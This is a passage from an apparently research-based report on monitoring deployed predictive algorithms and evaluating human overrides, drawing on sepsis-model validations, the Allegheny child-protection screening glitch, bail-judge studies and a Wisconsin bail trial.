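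Feng and colleagues also tried a naive chart that ignored performativity. It was the fastest to detect a change that affected every patient, but largely because the precision it measured had already fallen when the model went into use. In some other settings it was among the slowest.

For this model, they judged the overconfidence check on routine data a reasonable choice. It needs no randomisation or preliminary study of how doctors respond to the model, but it assumes there are no hidden factors. An alarm could also mean that the model was badly calibrated from the start, and it does not show how far precision has fallen. Ansari and colleagues add that in earlier simulations by Feng's group, a similar test became less effective as doctors trusted the model more, which is when performativity distorts the data most.

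A hospital could get cleaner data by hiding the scores of some randomly chosen patients from their doctors. This becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the model, because those patients may get worse care.

### Having experts decide a random sample again

Where there is no later outcome to check against, as with many benefit decisions, an organisation can ask experts to decide a random sample of cases again. This is called audit sampling. If the error rate is p and the organisation wants a margin of error of m, with 95% confidence, the number of cases it needs is:

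n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating an error rate near 5% with a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 1,825 cases, or more than 900 hours of expert time at half an hour per case. A margin of two points requires only about 460 cases.

A very high error rate shows up much sooner. In 30 cases, a system with a 5% error rate would make one or two errors on average, and six or more only about 0.3% of the time. A system with a 40% error rate would make at least six errors more than 99% of the time. An expert who checked 30 of Michigan's computer-only fraud findings would probably have found about 25 that the agency later reversed. Finding no errors in 30 cases is weaker evidence, because that result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

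Finding rare mistakes this way requires checking many cases. In the first section's example, the fraud tool cleared 876 applications, of which three were fraudulent. A random sample of 300 cleared applications would contain about one of them. The agency could sample a larger share of the applications that scored just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for the oversampling, as a lender can with its lottery.

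The experts also make mistakes. If the system and the experts each get 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, independently of each other, they will disagree in 9.5% of cases, and counting every disagreement as a system error will make the system's error rate look almost twice as high as it is. If the experts can see the system's decision, they may accept its errors. An organisation can limit both problems by hiding the system's decision from the experts and having a second expert review each disagreement.

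### Late outcomes and small groups

A readmission model's precision takes at least 30 days to measure, and a lending model's can take years because a loan can take that long to go bad. If a hospital flags 20 patients a day, it will have flagged about 600 before it has full results for the first day's patients. Counting only the results that have come in so far would make precision look too high, because a patient who returns after three days counts immediately, but one who stays well counts only after 30.

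In the meantime, an organisation can track figures it has immediately, such as the share of cases flagged or the number of records with missing data. The hospitals in the COVID-19 study could see the jump in sepsis alerts within three weeks without knowing who had sepsis. But such checks can miss a change in how records relate to outcomes, because the model may flag the same share of people as before but be wrong about more of them.

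Changes in accuracy also take longer to detect for small groups of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits over about 24 weeks. They checked its performance weekly and found no drift. There were 5,832 sepsis cases by the definition used to train the model, or about 240 a week, but only 36 were among patients recorded as multiracial or of another race, or about three every two weeks. If the model caught 60% of those 36, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, even with all the study's data. A hospital would need several years of data, or data from other hospitals, to detect anything but a very large decline in accuracy for this group.

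### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2021 to 2026

The first version of the sepsis model became notorious because of an independent test covering 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom a warning would have been most useful.

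Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, explains that such poor performance could go unnoticed because doctors and nurses see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge the model's overall performance from them.

Drift may explain little of the gap between this result and Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that staff had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores from after treatment began. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction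 Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version found AUC values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The second version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues examined 227,091 visits and set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 13% |
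| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 20% |

The first version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and precision of 7% to 14%. Even with the new version, at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

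The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, when the new version is unreliable if there is no blood count yet. These patients were 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the share caught there to about 42%.

Performativity may have made the new version look better than it is. A case counted as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt them to do, so a false alarm could count as a correct prediction. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

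Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model without showing staff the scores. They found an AUC of 0.89 using the definition of sepsis from training, and 0.85 and 0.94 using two others. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, precision was 11%. But two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and these patients are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. Among those admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The differences among the four health systems studied by Wong, Currey and colleagues may have a similar cause, since the typical visit lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and almost a day at Michigan.

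Not every hospital has switched to the second version, despite better evidence. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### How many organisations monitor their systems?

Most American hospitals that use predictive models say they monitor them. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed a national survey and found that in 2024, 58.1% of these hospitals evaluated all or most of their models after launch, and about another fifth evaluated a few or some. The share that checked all or most models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

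These are the hospitals' own answers, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a weekly control chart to an annual meeting. The share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year. In 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

Courts may lack the data for an evaluation. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 10* reports that some of the organisation's members tried to assess California's legislation on pretrial risk tools. They found inadequate data on who was in jail awaiting trial, and no studies of how the thresholds for low, medium and high risk would affect the number of people held.

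US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put monitoring and other safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of what agencies have published, lists 445 high-impact systems. Agencies reported that monitoring was established for 40 of them and still being set up for 87. They did not report whether the other 318 had monitoring.

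An agency may monitor a system without reporting it, and some of the systems are not yet in use. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 systems. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the department had 90 systems in use in April and filled in the safeguard information for all of them. NASA was still developing monitoring for its only high-impact system. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.

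## Do people override the right decisions?

Monitoring can show how often an algorithm is wrong. If staff can override it, the organisation also needs to know whether they are changing its wrong answers or its right ones. Suppose an algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer overrides 100 of the 1,000 at random. About 10 of the overrides correct a mistake and about 90 make a right answer wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to about 82%.

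| Overrides | Mistakes fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 100, chosen at random | 10 | 90 | 82% |
| 100, of which 30 hit mistakes | 30 | 70 | 86% |
| 100, of which 50 hit mistakes | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 100, of which 70 hit mistakes | 70 | 30 | 94% |

If h is the share of overrides that hit real mistakes, then:

change in accuracy = override rate × (2h − 1)

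Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct a mistake. Suppose an algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects 30 mistakes in 100 overrides finds three times as many as random overrides would, but still lowers accuracy from 90% to 86%. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, the reviewer has to override wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones to raise accuracy. A less accurate algorithm is easier to improve by review. If it were wrong in 30% of cases, a little over twice the rate would be enough.

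An override rate alone doesn't measure the quality of the review. The rate is 10% in four of the five rows above, and accuracy ranges from 82% to 94%. A rate of zero could mean that staff read every file and agreed, or that they didn't open any.

The 50% rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose officers review a fraud tool's decisions, and a missed fraud is four times as bad as a needless flag. Officers who clear applications the tool flagged then improve on its decisions only if more than 80% of the applications they clear are honest. Flagging applications the tool cleared helps if more than 20% of the ones they flag are fraudulent.

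### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research on two forms of it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when pilots in highly automated cockpits rely on automatic cues instead of looking for information themselves. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, as when a doctor orders an invasive test the patient did not need. Time pressure and complex tasks seem to make people rely on such systems too much, and having to answer for their decisions seems to make them more careful.

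People can also intervene in the wrong cases. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate (cited in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*).

Agreeing with an algorithm isn't in itself a sign of bias. A reviewer who accepts every answer from an algorithm that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, and may have no way to do better. To show automation bias, a researcher has to find wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepted despite having good reason to reject them.

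Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person. In one line of experiments, people forecast MBA students' performance from their admissions data, and some preferred human judgement even when they had seen evidence that the algorithm was better. Giving people some control over the algorithm can reduce this reluctance, and studies have found that people will knowingly give up some accuracy to get that control. There is also evidence that people without expertise sometimes give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

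De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that whether people show automation bias or algorithm aversion depends partly on the type of task. Most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a control system, where someone could in principle discover the true answer now. Most evidence of aversion comes from forecasting, where even the best possible model will often be wrong. If 20% of borrowers with a certain score default, a lender that approves them all will be wrong about one in five, so its staff will have many failures to remember.

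### The Allegheny County glitch

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave child protection staff wrong scores, which no ethics board would let researchers do deliberately. Workers on the county's hotline decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the county will place a child outside the home, and another predicts whether somebody will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", though the worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

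Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation could leave out part of a family's record. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have shown. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate by law. A score is "wrong" here if it differed from the one the tool should have shown, whatever later happened to the child. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

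The workers took the tool into account when choosing which reports to investigate. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports that met the test for a mandatory label. They also overrode the tool, declining to investigate 34% of all reports that carried the label and 43% of those that carried it by mistake.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have had good reason. Of the families investigated in this range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

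The workers had heard the call and could look up the county's records, which still contained the correct figures. They had also learned to do the job without a score, so they were used to reading the raw records. Nobody knows whether people hired after the tool's launch would have done as well. The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have helped workers discover the fault, or might have persuaded them to stop checking the original records.

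A follow-up by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, gives reasons for caution. The fault's false zeros changed nothing for families with no record, so the underscored families probably differed from the others to begin with. The follow-up therefore compared reports with the same intended score, adjusting for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher than when it was correct. Once the county investigated, the odds that it offered services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high. The workers seem to have picked up signs of danger that even the correct score understated.

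The evidence is much weaker for labels that appeared by mistake. The follow-up's sample contained only 41 such reports, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Workers appeared more likely to investigate these reports than similar ones without the label, and the investigations appeared less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues see this as a hint of automation bias. The need to ask a supervisor may also have discouraged some workers from overriding the label. By contrast, most of the reports that wrongly lost their label still had fairly high scores, so the worker had some warning.

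People may also catch mistakes in one direction better than in the other. When officials in Maryland miscalculated sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount the ones that were too high but follow the ones for violent offences that were too low.

The overrides in Allegheny also affected racial disparities. After the tool launched, workers investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, the same nine-point gap as before. If the county had investigated the reports with the highest displayed scores, at the same overall rate, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. The workers followed the tool about equally for both groups, so the smaller gap came from the other information they used. This doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate, because nobody knows what happened to all the children whose reports they turned away.

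### Comparing bail judges with the tool at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) evaluates judges' overrides by what defendants did afterwards. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

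A judge may override the tool because they disagree about which defendants are risky, or because they agree with its ranking but want to jail fewer people. To isolate the disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with those the tool would make if it released the same share of defendants.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 128 of them (16%) commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or have a new arrest. The researchers compare this with releasing the 800 defendants to whom the tool gave the lowest scores. If 108 of those (13.5%) would have committed misconduct, the judge's choices added 20 cases with the same number of people in jail.

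effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The effect is zero for a judge who is more lenient than the tool but releases people in the same order, and negative for a judge who has useful extra information.

The tool's misconduct rate is hard to measure because judges jailed some of the people it would have released, so their conduct on release was never observed. This is known as the selective labels problem. But the court assigned judges to shifts so that they saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues took everyone with a score below a certain cut-off and plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate of those released. They then fitted a line to the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off had been released, as the tool would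 have done with that threshold. They repeated this for other cut-offs to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at each judge's overall release rate.

At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same estimates. About 69% of judges did worse than releasing the same number of people at random would have, though the margin of error on that figure is about 28 points.

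Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or had a new arrest, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if everyone had been released. If both figures are accurate, the judges jailed people who were safer on average than those they released. But the estimate has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be due to chance. Releasing everyone would not have reduced the total amount of misconduct. The judges released 83% of defendants, and about 13 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 15 of every 100 if all had been released.

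### What separated the better judges from the rest

Each judge had too few cases to be graded reliably, so Angelova and colleagues classed judges as "low-skill" if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool, and as "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group probably includes some judges who did not beat the tool, and is not the same as the 10% who did. As a group, though, high-skill judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the tool, while low-skill judges raised it by 3.5.

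The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at the same levels of risk and for defendants with similar records, so a court could not have found its weaker judges by counting overrides. In hiring, by contrast, a study that Angelova and colleagues cite found that managers who more often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. The differences in judges' performance did not seem to be luck. Judges who did well against the tool in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

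To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts that the tool used. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill judges did better than their model, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Both groups therefore seem to have interpreted the recorded facts similarly, but only the high-skill judges seem to have gained from whatever else they considered.

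The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report contained details that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address, telephone number (if any), and any warning from a pretrial officer that the person might harm somebody. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave less weight to the officers' warnings, which did predict it. Consistent habits of this kind explain only about 1.0 of the 3.5 points by which they fell short of the tool, and most of the rest looks like inconsistency.

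Judges were inconsistent partly because they reacted to recent cases. After a judge handled the case of someone charged with a homicide or another violent felony while already on release, low-skill judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, even though such a case gives almost no information about the next defendant. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the researchers found no clear fall in misconduct to justify the extra caution.

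Low-skill judges were also 9.9 percentage points more likely to require money bail from defendants with similar scores. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones said they paid more attention to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. With 62 judges and this many comparisons, some of the differences may be due to chance.

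### How far the bail result depends on its assumptions

The result depends on the extended lines being roughly right. Such estimates can depend heavily on the curve a researcher chooses, as an earlier section explained, but these lines don't have to go far because some judges released nearly all the defendants with low scores. Angelova and colleagues also extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the outcomes most favourable to the judges beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. Without the random assignment of judges, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse.

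By law, bail judges in this city may consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes, so their aims are easier to measure than those of a judge passing sentence. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent offences. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group. A judge who ignored the law and jailed people for some other reason would still count as less accurate, but would not necessarily be worse at predicting.

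Concern for racial equality does not explain the result either. Among defendants with the same underlying risk, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release rates than the tool did. The judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have smaller gaps.

The conditions that judges attach to release are harder to rule out as an explanation for some judges' better records. If addiction treatment prevents new arrests, a judge who orders it will have a better record even if they are no better at choosing whom to release. Some of the predictive skill reported in the study may therefore be skill at setting conditions that help people avoid arrest.

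All the judges had seen the tool's recommendation before they decided, and it influenced them: release rates dropped by about 14 points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. The study therefore compares a judge who has the tool with the tool alone, and does not show how the same judges would have done without it. (The next section turns to randomised trials, which can.)

### When a recommendation takes some of the blame

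Judges may also override a recommendation to protect themselves. Voters and newspapers may blame a judge if a released defendant commits a serious crime, but nobody will ever know whether a jailed defendant would have caused trouble. An uncertain judge therefore has a reason to be harsh that is unrelated to the defendant's risk.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky that added a recommendation to an existing prediction. The state already had a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. Officials turned the points into a low, moderate or high risk level, which they could read to the judge over the telephone. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officials calculated the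 risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges allowed release without money bail in only about 31% of these before the law took effect. Afterward, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, compared with high-risk cases. Judges still departed from the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered.

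For a more exact test, Albright compared defendants with 13 points, the highest moderate score, and those with 14, the lowest high score. Their predicted risks were almost the same, but after June 2011 only those with 13 points had a recommendation. The gap in lenient decisions between the two groups was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it, so the recommendation appears to have added 6.2 percentage points. That is an increase of roughly 40% relative to the 16% of defendants with 14 points who avoided money bail.

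Some of the change might be because the law also required judges to hear the risk level, which officials had not always mentioned before. This can be checked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. After the law, being labelled low rather than moderate raised the share of lenient decisions at this boundary by 9.9 percentage points, about 2.0 more than before. This suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the moderate-high boundary.

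Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, even though judges could see without a label that these people were low-risk. This suggests that the recommendation's effect did not come only from the information it gave judges about risk. Albright's explanation is that the law made a lenient mistake less damaging for the judge. As Albright puts it in McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

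This explanation fits the data, but nobody observed judges being blamed less or asked them why they had changed. The judges may have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Whatever their motive, the number of lenient decisions changed a great deal while the calculation of risk stayed the same. US immigration authorities may have caused a change in the other direction when they removed release recommendations from their risk tool. Release rates then fell by half, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

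According to Lee and colleagues, other work by Albright found that Kentucky's judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable White ones. In Allegheny, by contrast, human discretion led to a smaller racial gap than the tool's choices alone would have.

### Two scores for the same college applicant

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person. If staff follow whichever score they see, the decision about that person may depend on an arbitrary choice by the developer. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle, with 19,545 applications.

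The researchers built two models to predict, from past decisions, whether the university would admit an applicant. One learned from a single year of applications and the other from two. Their accuracy was similar, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82 in one test, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers picked one of the two scores at random and showed it to the admissions officers. The officers did not know which model had produced the score and saw no measure of its uncertainty. The experiment tested whether arbitrary differences in scores affected the officers' decisions, not whether the officers would use a warning about uncertainty well.

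When the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. There was also no consistent sign that larger disagreements between the models had larger effects.

The experiment cannot rule out an effect that would matter to applicants. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1, and on a base of 4.0%, a rise of 1.1 points would increase an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. When the two scores disagreed, they differed by only about two steps on average. An officer who ignores the difference between a 5 and a 7 might still respond to one between a 2 and a 9.

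The university used the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention. No score admitted or rejected anyone, and the officers also read essays and recommendation letters that the models either reduced to data or did not use. Unlike the judges in Kentucky, the officers had no algorithmic recommendation to follow or override, which may be why the score made so little difference.

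Ignoring an arbitrary difference is sensible, but an officer who never looked at the scores would have produced the same result. The experiment also cannot show whether the officers admitted the right people, because universities have several aims when choosing a class and there is no agreed correct answer.

### Why the Allegheny and bail results can both hold

The Allegheny workers overrode wrong labels more often than labels in general, while most bail judges made decisions worse by overriding their tool. These results measure different things, because a reviewer who overrides wrong answers more often than right ones can still lower overall accuracy. Suppose a reviewer overrides 43% of an algorithm's wrong answers and 34% of its right ones, roughly the rates for mandatory labels in Allegheny. If the algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 43 mistakes but overturns 306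 right answers, and accuracy falls from 90% to 64%. The reviewer can tell wrong answers from right ones to some extent, but not nearly well enough to justify so many overrides.

That calculation does not mean that the Allegheny workers made decisions worse. A high score is only one reason to investigate a family, and a worker who turned down a "mandatory" case might have known that a colleague had visited the family the week before. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that workers could resist some faulty scores, but they did not measure whether the county would have done better by following the tool every time. The workers therefore faced a much easier test than the one Angelova and colleagues applied to the judges.

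The tools also made different kinds of mistakes. In Allegheny, the software had lost facts that workers could still find in the county's records. A bail tool is mostly wrong about people who behave differently from others with the same record, and the file may not show who they are. A judge who searches the report for a clue will usually find something, such as a missing telephone number, whether or not it means anything.

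Both studies also report averages, and the people in them may differ widely. Some of the bail judges added useful information, and some of the hotline workers may have followed every label. The same person could fit both results. A judge might notice that a software fault had erased a defendant's ten previous convictions, and still be worse than the tool at predicting which of two ordinary defendants will miss a court date.

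## What did field trials of people working with an algorithm find?

A trial can compare people's decisions with and without an algorithm by showing its recommendation in randomly chosen cases and hiding it in the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial of bail decisions in Wisconsin, and *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports one of child protection decisions in Colorado. People made every decision in both trials, but the researchers could still estimate how well the algorithm would have done alone.

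### Comparing three ways of deciding with two groups of cases

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant without a deposit or require cash bail can make two kinds of error. A false negative is releasing somebody who then commits a crime, and a false positive is requiring cash bail from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Because of the selective labels problem, researchers can count the false negatives but not the false positives.

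Random assignment gets around this when the aim is only to compare the judge with and without the recommendation. About the same number of people in each group would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either releases each of these people, correctly, or makes a false positive. If the recommendation leads the judge to release five more of them, there must be five fewer false positives, even though nobody knows the total. Here is an example with 1,000 defendants in each group:

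| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested | 180 | 165 |
| Released, not arrested | 570 | 575 |
| Cash bail required | 250 | 260 |

The recommendation prevented 15 false negatives and five false positives, so the judge's error rate fell by two percentage points. The error rate itself is much less certain. Without the recommendation, it could be between 18.5% and 43%, depending on how the people who had to post bail would have behaved.

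If c is the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative, then:

change in harm per case = change in share released and arrested − c × change in share released and not arrested

In the example this is −0.015 − 0.005c, so the recommendation helps whatever the value of c. If it had prevented false negatives but added false positives, whether it helped would depend on c.

The method requires that showing the judge the recommendation affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. This might not hold if the judge reads the score aloud in court, because the defendant might behave differently after hearing it. The method also requires that the recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next. But it does not require records of everything the judge considered, which is an advantage over many of the methods in earlier sections.

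To assess the algorithm alone, researchers calculate its recommendation for every defendant, including those for whom the judge never saw it. Cases where the judge and the algorithm agree do not affect the difference between their error rates, because both are right or both are wrong. Where the judge released somebody for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, the outcome shows which of them was right. Where the judge required cash bail but the algorithm recommended release, researchers cannot observe what the person would have done if released without it, so they can only put bounds on the difference between the error rates.

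The bounds are narrower when the judge and the algorithm agree more often. Having two groups of similar people also helps. If the judge releases more of the people the algorithm would release in one group than in the other, the extra outcomes from that group are also informative about the other.

### The bail trial in Dane County

The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor tool described in the first section. The tool scores a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local considerations to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

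Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and describe the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings. In an earlier draft, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the number of cases for each combination of recommendation and decision:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
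|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Release | 195 | 162 |
| Release | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when it was hidden from the judge and 75.5% when it was visible, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The judge still overrode 48% of the visible recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for release. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases in both groups, so the tool had little effect on how many people had to post it.

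Showing the judge the recommendation did not detectably change the overall error rate, or the rate of false positives or false negatives, whether an error meant misjudging the risk of a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. A simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed somewhat by adjusting for defendants' characteristics. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the trial could still have missed a modest change in either direction.

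The tool alone would have been harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following it every time would have produced substantially more false positives. The table helps explain how they could tell without knowing every outcome. Suppose a quarter of the 195 people whom the judge released against the hidden recommendation were arrested for a new crime, about the rate in the whole sample. Following the tool would then have meant needless cash bail for the other 146. The judge required cash bail from 89 people whom the tool would have released. Even if none of those 89 would have committed a crime, following the tool would have produced 57 more false positives than the judge's decisions did.

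The same numbers leave the false negatives uncertain. The tool would have required bail from the 49 people who were arrested after the judge released them, but it might have released up to 89 others who would have committed crimes. The trial found no clear difference in false negatives for most groups of defendants.

Whether the judge or the tool is better therefore depends on how harmful each type of error is. When the outcome was a new crime, the judge was clearly better if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as harmful as a false negative. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. No weighting tested, from 0.01 to 100, clearly favoured the tool. The low threshold for violent crime is weaker evidence for the judge than it appears, because only 5% of defendants committed a violent crime, so almost any demand for cash bail counts as needless. Analysing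 one outcome at a time also penalises the harsher decision-maker. For example, requiring cash bail from somebody who would have missed court but committed no crime counts as an error in the analysis of new crimes.

The finding that the tool was too harsh applies to its recommendations as written, and a court could make them less harsh by raising the threshold for cash bail. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with their tool at the same release rate, which removed differences in harshness. Their finding that most judges did worse than the tool is therefore compatible with the Dane County result.

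Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on the same defendants. They gave it the facts the tool used and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have required needless cash bail much more often than the judge did. Newer models might do better. Researchers could test them on the same data without another trial, since the method needs only a recommendation for each past case.

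The trial also evaluated only one judge, an important limitation that Grimon and Mills point out. The 1,891 cases may give a good picture of how that judge used the tool, but the previous section showed how much judges differ. A judge who was unusually good at assessing defendants would have little to gain from a tool and would make it look bad by comparison.

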